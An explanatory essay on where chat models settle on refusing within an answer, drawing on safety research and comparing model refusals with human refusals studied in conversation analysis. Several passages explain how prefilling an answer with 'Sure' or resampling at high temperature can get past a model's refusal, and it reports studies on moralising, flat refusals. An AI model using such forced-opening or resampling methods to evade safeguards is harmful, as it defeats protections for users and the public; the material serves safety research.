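# Where in a response a language model decides to refuse, and whether that decision can be spread out

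## What does it mean to say that a model decides at some point in its answer?

A refusal is a response in which a chat model declines to do what the user asked, usually because its developer trained it to treat such requests as harmful. Most refusals are short and open with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that". People, by contrast, tend to refuse late, in several parts and with reasons. This difference matters for safety because someone who can change the first few words of a model's answer can often change whether it refuses. Researchers therefore ask where in a response a model settles on refusing or complying, and whether it could still be able to refuse later in the response.

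"Decides" is shorthand. It describes how the probability of a refusal moves as the text grows, and implies nothing about deliberation.

### How a chat model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The program can either take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that makes the draw more or less random. Only the text needs to carry over from one step to the next, because any earlier computations stored to save time could be rebuilt from it.

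Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that chat models work the same way. Software converts the conversation into one long sequence, with formatting tokens to mark who is speaking, and the model continues it. The assistant header is the group of formatting tokens that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Without it, a model may continue the user's message.

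Since the model only continues text, someone else can write the start of its answer. This is called prefilling, or a forced opening. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says the reply continues immediately from the supplied words, but its *migration guide* warns that Claude Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, returns an error instead. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can still prefill its answers.

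Some models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text, before the final answer, and a decision to refuse can develop there. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, argue that a chat model without a chain of thought must decide before its first response token, because that token already belongs to "Sorry, I can't" or to "Sure, I can". Such models may behave this way, but the way they generate text doesn't require it. A model computes new probabilities at every token, so it could restate the request in twenty neutral words before it starts to refuse or comply.

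The model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer adds its result to a running list of numbers, often thousands long. The list at one token and one layer is called a hidden state, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states, such as those from requests the model refused and requests it answered. The most common kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

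### Comparing two models at one position

Much of the evidence on refusal comes from comparing a safety-trained model with its base model. The usual measure of the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For next-token probabilities P from one model and Q from the other, it is the sum, over all tokens, of P × ln(P/Q). It is zero when both models give every token the same probability.

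Suppose the vocabulary held only two words, "Sorry" and "Sure". After a harmful request, the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), which is 0.989 − 0.195, or about 0.79. If at some later position the safety-trained model gave 0.52 and 0.48 and the base model gave 0.50 and 0.50, the divergence would be 0.0008, roughly a thousandth as much. The result depends on the order in which the models are compared. With the base model as P, the first comparison gives 1.03.

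In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) computed this divergence at successive positions of harmful answers and found the largest values in the opening. These values show where training changed the model's predictions, but not necessarily where the model decides to refuse. Training that only replaced "I can't" with "I cannot" would produce a large divergence without changing whether the model refuses.

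### Three ways to locate a decision

Resampling uses only the model's text. Researchers keep the first few tokens of an answer, have the model finish it many times, and count how many of the finished answers refuse. Repeating this from successive positions shows how the refusal rate changes over the course of the answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed a token-by-token version for question answering with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They took one answer as a base path, swapped in the probable alternative tokens at each position, and measured how the mix of final answers changed. On one trivia question, the correct actress was the most common final answer until token 34, where the distribution suddenly concentrated on a wrong one.

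The commitment point of an answer is the position after which resampling the rest almost never changes whether the model refuses. Establishing this takes many samples. Yamaguchi and colleagues drew ten completions per position, which is enough to show a large change in the refusal rate. But ten refusals out of ten are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that complies about a quarter of the time.

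The curve also depends on how the program picks tokens. Greedy decoding allows only one continuation, so the request fixes the outcome and every commitment point falls before the first token. Under random sampling, the outcome can vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels (refusal, partial answer or full answer) in different runs. Some of this variation is noise from the hardware and the judge, since 5% to 12% of requests changed label even under greedy decoding.

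Probing tests how early the outcome can be read from the hidden states. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the last token before the answer to predict whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. On seven open models, it ranked a refused request above an answered one more than 99% of the time. The probe had found a strong tendency before the answer started, but random sampling could still change the outcome. When the team drew ten answers per request at a temperature of 2.0, a very random setting, between 14.5% and 38% of the requests that the models refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

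Probes may also pick up the next word instead of the outcome. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on logic puzzles in which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, named a wrong candidate before reaching the right answer. Just before the wrong name appeared, a probe identified that name 97% of the time. A probe trained on the final answer was right 22% of the time at the same positions, barely above chance. With a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the name about to appear. The concern still applies to refusals, because a hidden state one token before "sorry" has to contain whatever produces "sorry". A successful probe there adds little to what we learn from reading the answer.

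To intervene is to change something and observe the result. A forced opening is an intervention on the text. To intervene inside the model, researchers often subtract the average hidden state over accepted requests from the average over refused ones. They call the difference a refusal direction, and can add it to the hidden states or remove it. If refusals then appear or vanish, the direction influences the outcome, which a probe can't establish. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed experiments in which removing information that a probe could read did little harm to the model's performance.

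An intervention can locate a decision, though, only if it is confined to a position, and often it is not. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports steering a model's answers along a direction that was readable before the reasoning began. The steering was applied at every token after the prompt, including those of the answer, so part of the effect may have come from changing the final words directly. A null result is also ambiguous. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model may hold the same information in several places, so that deleting one copy changes nothing.

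The three methods can give three different positions for the same answer without any of them being wrong. Resampling finds where the text fixes the outcome, probing finds where information about it first becomes available, and intervention finds where a change still has an effect. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in answers to mathematics problems, reported in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut a model's chain of thought after each sentence and forced an immediate answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and later sentences seemed to add nothing. But when they corrupted half of the numbers after that boundary, gpt-oss-20b changed its answer in 28% of runs, so an answer that is settled when the text is left alone can still change when the text is altered.

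Harmfulness can also remain detectable in a model's activations even when it no longer leads the model to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that probes could still detect harmful content deep into forced answers that the models had almost stopped refusing.

### An example with invented numbers

Two imaginary models receive the same harmful request. Each opens with "I can't" 92% of the time and "Sure" the other 8%. The table gives the chance that the finished answer contains a refusal when the answer is resampled from each starting point. All the figures are made up.

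| Text of the answer so far | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91% | 98% |
| "I can't" | 99% | 99% |
| "Sure" | 2% | 90% |
| "Sure", then 200 tokens of compliance | 1% | 80% |

The top row follows from the two below it. For model A it is 0.92 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.02, or 0.91, and for model B it is 0.92 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.90, or 0.98. The two models behave much alike in ordinary use. Under greedy decoding they behave identically, since both write "I can't" and go on to refuse. A probe trained on greedy outcomes could therefore score equally well on both.

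Model A has reached its commitment point by the end of its opening, whether that is "I can't" or "Sure". Model B has reached its commitment point after "I can't" but not after "Sure". Half of its answers that start with "Sure" turn into refusals within 200 tokens, and another 40% do so later.

The lower two rows show recoverability, the chance that a model stops and refuses at a given position after the response has begun to comply. Researchers usually measure it with forced openings, because a well-trained model seldom begins a harmful answer on its own. Zhang and colleagues, for example, supplied the first part of a harmful answer, let the model continue, and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so they would have missed a refusal at token 60. Qi and colleagues instead had GPT-4 judge whether the output was harmful, which measures something slightly different, since a model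 can trail off into something harmless without refusing.

### Three meanings of "spread out"

A proposal to spread a refusal through the response could mean any of three things.

"Spread out" could describe the wording of a refusal. A model might thank the user, explain the danger, suggest something safer and decline only in the last sentence. If resampling from "Thank you" already gives a refusal 99 times in 100, the decision is concentrated at the start even though the wording is spread across the answer. Such a model may be more pleasant to use, but it may also be as vulnerable as model A when someone forces its answer to begin with "Sure".

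Spreading out a decision could also mean that the outcome stays undecided for a long time. For example, a model might restate the request at length, with the chance of refusal staying near 50%, until one word tips it towards a five-word refusal. The decision comes late, but the refusal is still short, and the model may be unable to reverse course after the tipping word. Indecision also has no value in itself, since a user who is refused can ask again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of refusal, five independent attempts produce at least one answer 97% of the time. Larsen found that decisions were least stable where the limits of harm were unclear, above all in requests for copyrighted text, and suggests that training should penalise inconsistency. A late decision can be better if the model uses the intervening text to work something out, such as what the user probably wants, but delay alone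 doesn't improve the decision.

Model B has lasting recoverability, which requires neither of the other two properties. It can refuse bluntly, in its first two words, with the outcome 98% certain before it writes anything. It stands out because it can still recover when an attacker or an unlucky sample puts it on a path it rarely takes by itself. Qi and colleagues call this ability to recover from a harmful start "deep safety alignment".

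Of the three, only recoverability is clearly desirable for safety, and only for harmful requests. A model that stops halfway through harmless answers is less useful. Recovery also happens only after the model has started answering, so if model B stops at token 200, the user has already read the first 200 tokens.

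## How do people build a refusal in conversation?

People who turn down an invitation usually do it in several steps, in a fairly predictable order. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk in fine detail, have been describing that order since the early 1970s. The human refusals they describe can be compared with those of a model that opens with "I can't". But their work mostly covers the wording and timing of refusals, and both are weak evidence about when a speaker decides to refuse.

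### Paired actions and preference

Much of conversation comes in pairs, such as a greeting and a return greeting, a question and an answer, or an invitation and an acceptance or refusal. Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks, two founders of conversation analysis, named this unit the adjacency pair. The first half limits what can sensibly come next. Pillet-Shore (2017) points out in *Preference Organization* that "I love you too" would be a strange reply to an offer of coffee, because an offer needs an answer that accepts or declines it.

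Accepting goes along with what the other person has started, while declining blocks it and may embarrass them. Sacks, and after him Anita Pomerantz and John Heritage, showed that speakers build the two responses differently. People tend to accept at once, in a few words and without explanation, but when they refuse they tend to delay, soften the refusal and give a reason. Analysts call the answer that the first speaker's turn was built to receive the preferred response, and the answer that goes against it the dispreferred response.

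These terms do not describe what anyone wants. *On an Actual Virtual Servo-Mechanism for Guessing Bad News* (Schegloff, 1988) gives the example of a guest who declines with every sign of reluctance although relieved to have an excuse. A "no" can also be the preferred response, as it is to the question "You're not going, are you?" Pomerantz found that when people criticise themselves, the preferred response is to disagree with them. A dinner guest offered the last piece of pie may also do better to decline if the host has had none.

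### One guest, two invitations

Textbooks often illustrate the difference with two invitations from a single telephone call. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, call the host Rose and the guest Bea. In one invitation, Rose asks why Bea doesn't come and see her sometimes. Bea begins her answer, "I would like to", before Rose has finished the word "sometimes".

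The other invitation is for coffee that same morning. Bea begins her answer with an audible breath and a trace of laughter. She then says "Well", followed by "that's awfully sweet of you" and "I don't think I can make it this morning". Finally, she explains that she is running an advertisement in the newspaper and has to stay near the phone.

The breath, the "well" and the thanks form the preface, which comes before the refusal itself. According to Pillet-Shore, an opening "well" signals that a straightforward answer is not coming. By giving thanks, Bea treats the invitation as a kindness without yet answering it. She then softens the refusal with "I don't think", which makes it sound uncertain although she leaves no room for negotiation, and with "can", which presents it as a matter of ability instead of willingness.

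Analysts call the explanation an account. Heritage noticed that most accounts have a "no fault" quality, meaning that something prevents the speaker from accepting and nobody is to blame. Bea's account works because the call predates mobile phones. It also preserves the idea that she would have liked to come, which "I don't want to" would have contradicted.

Some refusals contain no explicit words of refusal. Schegloff describes a call in which Vicky invites Karen over to watch a play on television. Karen pauses, asks which play it is, pauses again, and says that her mother has just asked her to watch it with her. Karen gives only this account, so Vicky has to infer the refusal. In another call, Emma invites Nancy to come down and visit, and Nancy replies that Emma is a real sweetheart. Kendrick and Torreira count this as a refusal because the compliment comes where an acceptance was due.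 A search for stock refusal phrases, such as the one Zhang and colleagues ran on model answers, would miss both refusals.

Speakers also postpone a refusal through grammar. Tanaka (2008), in *Delaying dispreferred responses in English*, compared English with Japanese, where speakers can hold back the refusing part by reordering the main parts of a sentence. English word order is less flexible, so English speakers put optional material first or use phrases like "what I was thinking was".

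People in many cultures give reasons when they refuse, as English-speaking telephone callers do. For *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) filmed everyday life in eight cultures on five continents and identified about 1,100 occasions when someone needed immediate help, such as having a knife passed to them. People complied seven times as often as they refused. Most who complied did so silently, by simply passing the knife, for example. Nearly all refusals were spoken, and people normally gave a reason for refusing but none for helping. Some people ignored the request, and speakers of Murrinhpatha in northern Australia did this more than others.

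### What 195 telephone replies show

To measure how regular this pattern is, Kendrick and Torreira collected every request, offer, invitation, proposal and suggestion in 185 recorded telephone calls. They counted a reply as an acceptance if any part of it accepted, and as a refusal otherwise. They ignored breaths, "well" and silence when classifying replies, because those were the features they wanted to test. An assistant independently labelled a fifth of the cases and agreed with them 87% of the time. Of the 195 replies in the final collection, 123 (63%) were acceptances and 72 (37%) were refusals.

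Replies that opened with "well", "um" or an audible breath were much more likely to be refusals than replies that opened with none of them. "Well" opened 29% of the refusals and 5% of the acceptances, or about 21 and 6 replies. Hearing "well" should therefore raise a listener's estimate of a refusal from 37% to 78% (21 of 27). An opening "um" should raise it to 67% and an audible breath to 60%. If the reply opens with none of the three, the estimate should fall to 21%.

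The 78% depends on how common refusals are. "Well" was six times as frequent in refusals as in acceptances, so hearing it multiplies the listener's initial odds of a refusal by six. If only one reply in ten is a refusal, "well" would raise the estimate from 10% to 40%. About a third of the refusals also had none of these signals (a breath, "well" or "um") at the start.

Delay is more complicated than the textbooks had suggested. A reply has no single starting point, so Kendrick and Torreira measured the time from the end of the invitation to three places in the reply.

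| Measured up to | Most common timing | Late acceptances | Late refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sound, including a breath | Refusals about 50 ms earlier than acceptances | 4% after 750 ms | 15% after 750 ms |
| The first word, including "well" or "um" | About 250 ms for both | 9% after 700 ms | 25% after 700 ms |
| The first word after any "well" or "um" | About 300 ms for acceptances, 600 ms for refusals | 20% after 600 ms | 47% after 600 ms |

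The first sound of a typical refusal comes slightly earlier than that of an acceptance, because refusals more often start with a breath, and people feel free to breathe in while someone else is still talking. The delay comes from what the speaker puts between that first sound and the first proper clause. The measured delay therefore depends heavily on which point is timed. Bea's first sound came 151 ms after the invitation, but her word "that's" came after 767 ms. Even "that's" was part of her thanks, so her actual refusal came later than any of the three measures would show.

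When 700 ms or more passed before the first word, about 62% of the replies were refusals (18 of 29, calculated from the percentages). A long silence therefore suggests a refusal, though less strongly than "well" does, and most refusals come without one. Earlier research missed this pattern because it compared averages. Stivers and colleagues, for instance, reported in 2009 that "no" answers came an average of about 400 ms after a question and "yes" answers about 75 ms after. A few very slow refusals can produce such a difference even if the typical "yes" and "no" are equally fast.

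The collection probably understates the delay before refusals, because slow refusals were the most likely to be left out. Kendrick and Torreira excluded 33 exchanges in which the first speaker added something after a pause, or the two speakers exchanged other remarks before the answer, because they couldn't measure the gap cleanly. In one of them, a man suggests to a woman that they meet the next night, and she says nothing for over a second. She then repeats "tomorrow night", he adds that it is Saturday, and she says she doesn't know about that.

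### The action and its format

The way a reply sounds doesn't always show whether it is an acceptance or a refusal. Kendrick and Torreira separated the action (accepting or refusing) from the format (plain, or with hedges and delays). A qualified acceptance is a "yes" with reservations, such as "Yes, as far as I know", or an "okay" in an audibly unhappy voice. A flat rejection contains an explicit "no" or its equivalent and nothing to soften it. For example, when Mark asks Nan whether she wants to go to the carnival, she says "Oh no" after a tenth of a second, then pauses before adding that she is too tired.

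| | Plain format | Dispreferred format |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 87 replies, most often after about 275 ms | 36 replies, most often after about 500 ms |
| Refusal | 18 replies, most often about 50 ms before the other speaker finishes | 54 replies, most often after about 325 ms |

Response times are measured to the first word, even if that word is "well". They are more closely related to the format of the reply than to whether it accepts or refuses. The fastest group of replies is made up of refusals, and the slowest of acceptances. Of the replies that began between 150 and 300 ms, 76% had a plain format, compared with 15% of those that began after 600 ms. After waiting half a second, a listener should still expect a "yes", but probably one with conditions.

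A flat rejection that would offend after an invitation can be polite after an offer of payment. When Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit in return for a favour, Joy cuts in with "for goodness sake no". Hesitating would have suggested that Joy had done the favour in the hope of a reward.

This separation matters more than the timings for working out where a decision is made. Speakers choose a format for delivering their answer, and they can choose either format whichever answer they give. A long preface is therefore no evidence that a speaker, or a model, was undecided.

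### How listeners hear a pause

Listeners adjust their expectations while they wait for a reply. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015) reports an experiment in which 32 Dutch speakers listened to 120 invitations, offers, requests and proposals from real telephone calls while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers had replaced each original reply with a recorded "yes" or "no" that came after either 300 or 1,000 ms of background noise.

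They looked for the N400, a negative shift in the signal that peaks about 400 ms after a word begins and is larger when the word fits its context poorly. "No" produced a larger N400 than "yes" after the short gap, but the difference disappeared after the long gap. Listeners apparently expect a quick answer to be positive and give up that expectation as the silence continues. They did not come to expect a refusal, because a late "yes" would then have produced a larger N400 than a late "no".

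"No" also produced a later, positive shift towards the front of the head after both gaps. Bögels and colleagues suggest that this shift reflects the social harm of refusing, which is worse when "no" comes without an explanation. But they could not rule out the simpler possibility that it occurred because "no" is less common, since "yes" appears at least five times as often in the Dutch recordings they used. The volunteers were also overhearing strangers and had nothing at stake in the answers.

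In *Conversational expectations get revised as response latencies unfold* (2019), the same team, Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, gave listeners a reason to expect a "yes" or a "no" before the dialogue started. This time, brain activity differed during the silence itself, from about 400 ms into the gap, depending on which answer they expected. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people waiting for a "yes" expect it sooner than people waiting for a "no". The positive shift after "no" shrank to a statistical trend, which would fit the idea that a missing account had caused part of it.

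When people can see each other, silence is one of several cues to the coming reply. Emmendorfer and Holler (2025), in *Facial signals shape predictions about the nature of upcoming conversational responses*, show that listeners also use the face. Text messages remove the face, the voice and the breath, so they are the closest human case to a written chat with a model. Rendle-Short (2015), in *Dispreferred responses when texting*, examined 329 exchanges containing a request or an invitation. Replies that took more than a minute were much more likely to be a "no" than a "yes".

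So delay is also associated with refusal in writing, but over minutes instead of milliseconds. Written delays are harder to interpret, because someone who answers late may have been busy with something else, such as driving. A text message also arrives all at once, so its reader gets the "well" and the refusal together. A preface like this can still soften a written "no", but it can't give much advance warning of it.

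### What the other person can do with the delay

That advance warning is useful in speech because the person who made the request can still change it. Sacks and Pomerantz discuss an exchange in which one speaker asks, "D'they have a good cook there?" After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same speaker adds, "Nothing special?", and the other replies "No", explaining that everybody takes turns. The revision changes the preferred answer from "yes" to "no", so the reply agrees with the question instead of going against it.

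An inviter can also use the delay to propose another day or make the offer more attractive. People also withdraw a request by answering it themselves. One caller, quoted by Bögels and colleagues in 2019, asks whether the other man will be in his office on Monday, waits almost two seconds, and says "Probably not". Heritage concluded that delaying refusals makes them rarer, because people change or withdraw some requests before anyone has to refuse them. Accepting quickly makes acceptances more common, because it leaves no time for second thoughts.

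Schegloff conjectured that speakers can steer someone who is guessing at bad news by timing alone, with a quick "no" meaning "not as bad as that" and a slow one meaning "worse". The conjecture rests mainly on a dinner at which two guests try to guess what is wrong with the dessert. Their hosts instantly reject the guess that there is no dessert, then reject jelly and fig biscuits progressively later and less firmly. Each guess is less gloomy than the last. In a different conversation, Hyla tells Nancy that she has done a terrible thing, and Nancy guesses that Hyla telephoned a certain young man. Hyla waits 0.4 seconds before saying "No", and Nancy soon guesses correctly that Hyla called a different man, which is worse.

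Listeners can also misread a delay. *Subsequent Actions Engendered by the Absence of an Immediate Response* (2022) describes a Chinese couple discussing dinner. The husband proposes hotpot and, after 3.2 seconds of silence, asks, "You don't want to?" His wife says that isn't it and asks where they should eat. *When delayed responses are productive* (2020) reports a more systematic exception from police negotiations, emergency calls, mediation and sales. When people have already resisted a proposal, a delay may mean they are about to give way. The pause separates the new answer from the earlier resistance and lets them change their minds with some dignity.

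In all of these cases, the outcome can depend on both people. A guest who is certain about refusing coffee this morning may still accept coffee tomorrow if the host suggests it during the pause. The pause allows the exchange to change course even when the person about to refuse has no doubts.

### When does the speaker decide?

The gap between two speakers is typically about 200 ms, but preparing even one word takes more than 600 ms. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, conclude that people must predict what the other speaker will say before that speaker finishes. About six of the 18 flat rejections began while the other person was still talking. Unless those speakers started talking before they had decided what to say, they had settled on "no" at least roughly half a second before the request ended.

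A quiz experiment shows how early people can start planning an answer. Bögels, Magyari and Levinson (2015), in *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question*, asked people questions in two versions. "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" gives the key clue, "007", halfway through, while "Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?" gives it only at the end. EEG signals associated with preparing speech appeared about half a second after the clue. When the clue came early, this was on average 2.4 seconds before the end of the question. The signals were much weaker in a second group who only memorised the questions, which suggests they reflected preparing an answer and not just understanding the question.

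Bea could have been just as quick. Rose said "this morning" before she offered coffee, and Bea already knew about her own newspaper advertisement. By the time Rose finished, Bea may have known for a second or more that she would refuse, and used the breath, the "well" and the thanks to do it politely.

But the quiz shows only that people can plan early. Its players had been told to answer quickly, and they had to recall a fact rather than weigh up an invitation. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) describes an experiment in which people often put off planning. Participants heard a description of four objects and then had to describe four others that were already in view. They usually looked at their own objects only when the first description was nearly over. Meyer suggests that waiting spares people the effort of holding a finished sentence in memory while they listen.

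Meyer also points out that speakers can begin before they have planned the whole answer, and that "well" is an easy word to begin with. A speaker might say "well" as a polite way to introduce a refusal they have already decided on, or to gain time to think, in which case the decision may come afterwards. Both uses would make "well" more common before refusals, so the 78% figure is not evidence for one over the other.

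Silence and breathing are just as ambiguous, because people can have an answer ready and wait to deliver it. Torreira, Bögels and Levinson (2015), in *Breathing for answering*, found that the breath before an answer usually starts just after the question ends, and they argued that people time both breaths and words by the last part of the question. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* (2023) similarly separates early planning from the later preparation of the tongue and lips. People may therefore choose an answer well before they start to speak. They may also be slower to say "no" partly for reasons that aren't social. In the laboratory experiments of *Working Together* (2018), people answered "yes" faster than "no" to simple questions about objects on a screen, even though a "no" could disappoint nobody.

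Researchers can settle this kind of question for a model by resampling, but nobody can rerun Bea's answer from "Well". The 78% comes from 27 different replies to different requests. Each speaker who said "well" may still have had a 22% chance of accepting, or 21 of them may have been certain to refuse and 6 certain to accept. So "well" predicts the outcome, but we can't tell whether the commitment point comes before or after it.

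One of those replies shows the difficulty. Margy has asked Emma to come and help with some bookkeeping, and Emma offers to come down later, after her soup and salad. Margy is silent for a full second, says "Well", pauses for another 0.7 seconds, and then says "Okay" in a low, flat voice. She may have been about to refuse and changed her mind during the second pause. She may just as well have decided to accept before she spoke, and wanted Emma to hear that she wasn't happy about it. Emma seems to have heard some reluctance, because she immediately asks whether the work has to be done now.

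## How does the wording of model refusals compare?

When a chat model refuses a harmful request, it usually writes that it can't help, explains what is wrong with the request and suggests something safer. Bea also gave her reason after refusing, but she began with thanks, softened the refusal and blamed nobody, all of which are rare in model refusals.

### How the refusals were counted

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed figures in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They applied categories from research on human refusals to answers that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen gave in May 2026. They tested 16 models, counting four twice because those can run with or without a chain of thought. Each model answered 200 harmful prompts once. Of these, 132 came from SORRY-Bench, a test set of requests that models are supposed to refuse, and 68 came from a collection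 of real conversations with chatbots.

The coding scheme has three layers. The first records whether the answer delivers all, part or none of what the user asked for. The second records the main reason for not delivering it: none, inability, the provider's rules, or the wrongness of the request. The third covers wording. It separates explicit refusals from implicit ones and records features such as apologies, hedges and alternatives.

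Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 answers. They agreed on every label in the first two layers and on nearly every label in the third. GPT-5.5 then labelled all 3,200 answers using the same codebook. Its first-layer labels matched the human labels on 95% of the 100 test answers.

Models refused 77% of the time and complied fully or partly 21% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, the provider's filter blocked the request and the user got no text from the model.

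"Refused" here means only that the model did not deliver the requested item. In one training example for the judge, a user asks for the code of a malicious program. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, apologises, claims that it can't write code, and then outlines the steps a malicious developer might take. The codebook counts this response as a refusal, but a safety test probably wouldn't.

### Explicit refusals, with alternatives

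Ninety percent of the refusals were explicit, and GPT-5.5 found no hedges in any of them. About 3% had an explanatory preface, meaning a specific comment about the request before the refusal. Models offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals, and in 39% they provided a safer alternative, such as steps for securing one's own account instead of steps for breaking into someone else's.

These averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the percentage of each model's refusals that had each feature.

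| Model | Explicit | Apology | Explanatory preface | Alternative offered | Alternative provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 94 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 40 | 0 | 52 | 66 |
| GPT-5.3 | 98 | 4 | 0 | 85 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 80 | 40 | 12 | 76 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 0 | 7 | 56 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 4 | 13 | 13 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 7 |
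| Qwen3-32B | 78 | 61 | 5 | 52 | 45 |

The figures for explanatory prefaces are unreliable. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human coders about this feature in three of the 77 refusals used to check it, an error rate of 4% for a feature that reportedly occurs 3% of the time. Their agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Li and colleagues also tried a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Among the refusals it labelled, it missed both prefaces that the human coders had found, and the only one it reported was a mistake. The kappa between the two AI judges was −0.02. Prefaces are probably uncommon, since the human coders agreed on every case and found only a handful. But the gap between 13% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1% for GPT-4o is weak evidence that the models differ.

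The category is also narrower than what conversation analysts call a preface. Under this codebook, Bea's thanks would count as "positive alignment", not an explanatory preface. Her "I don't think I can make it" would count as a hedge and an implicit refusal, and her reason as inability.

In 70% of the model refusals, the stated reason was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. The reason was the provider's rules in 6% and inability in only 1%, while 23% gave no reason. So the reasons models give nearly always find fault with what the user wants, whereas most of the reasons people give avoid blaming anybody. Zappavigna (2025) noticed a similar pattern in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, a study of chatbot language, where refusals opened with an apology and then moralised.

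Some of this contrast comes from the requests themselves. Nobody in the telephone recordings was asked to help with a violent crime, and people asked to do that might well leave out the "no fault" reasons too. A model would also mislead the user if it claimed it couldn't write a text that it could. The criticism of moralising is stronger for requests about suicide and self-harm. The models' refusals of these requests expressed more empathy than their other refusals, but about 40% still described the request as wrong. British clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude in such cases.

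### Are these flat rejections?

Most model refusals look like flat rejections, with an explicit "no" and nothing to soften it. Kendrick and Torreira put 18 of their 72 human refusals (25%) in this group. At least 94% of GPT-5.3's refusals were explicit and had no apology. Nobody has coded the human and model refusals with the same scheme, so the gap is only approximate, but it is too large for differences in coding to explain.

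A refusal's classification doesn't depend on what follows it. Nan's "Oh no" was a flat rejection even though she went on to say that she was too tired. Similarly, if a model writes "I can't help with that" and continues with three paragraphs of reasons and safer suggestions, its refusal is still flat, though the answer as a whole may be quite helpful.

GPT-4o is harder to classify. It gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and 72% of those unexplained refusals were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." An apology normally softens a refusal, but one repeated word for word whatever the request may not soften it much.

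A flat refusal isn't necessarily rude, either. Joy refused payment flatly because hesitating would have made her look interested in it. Similarly, a hedged refusal to someone who wants a weapon could suggest that the model might give way if pressed. Li and colleagues are more concerned about the effect on users, and argue that refusals protect the model's image as a moral authority at the user's expense. But they analysed only the text of the answers and did not ask users how the refusals felt.

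### The decline of the apology

OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. The decline was gradual at both companies, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each at 40%.

Other developers' models did not follow this trend. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, never apologised and usually wrote "I can't fulfill that request." Qwen3-32B, a later model, apologised in 61% of its refusals, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 14%. It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic removed the apologies on purpose. The apologies may have disappeared as a side effect of training for something else.

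Dropping the opening "I'm sorry" moves the explicit refusal, "I can't", only a few tokens closer to the start, but it matters more for measurement. Counting answers that contain "sorry" would catch nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals and almost none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, so a method that worked on models from 2024 could seriously undercount refusals by newer ones.

A chain of thought had little effect on the wording of refusals. In the four models that Li and colleagues ran with and without reasoning, turning it on changed how often a given feature appeared by 2 percentage points on average. The largest change was in Qwen3-32B, which recommended a morally better course of action in 61% of its refusals with reasoning and 48% without.

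### How users react to different refusals

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about technical limits and one about policy restrictions. Participants found brief refusals with no explanation the most frustrating, and rated them the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else.

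In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. They gave each participant eight questions to ask a chatbot, along with a harmless or malicious motive to imagine. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes to compile a coffee-table book, or to rework them into something offensive. The participant then read a prepared answer and rated it on several seven-point scales.

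Participants rated direct refusals ("I can't answer that") lowest, particularly on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again. They rated refusals with an explanation or a redirection higher, and slightly preferred explanations, mainly because they found them more transparent. They objected least to what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, a vague, general answer that never mentions refusing. It lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

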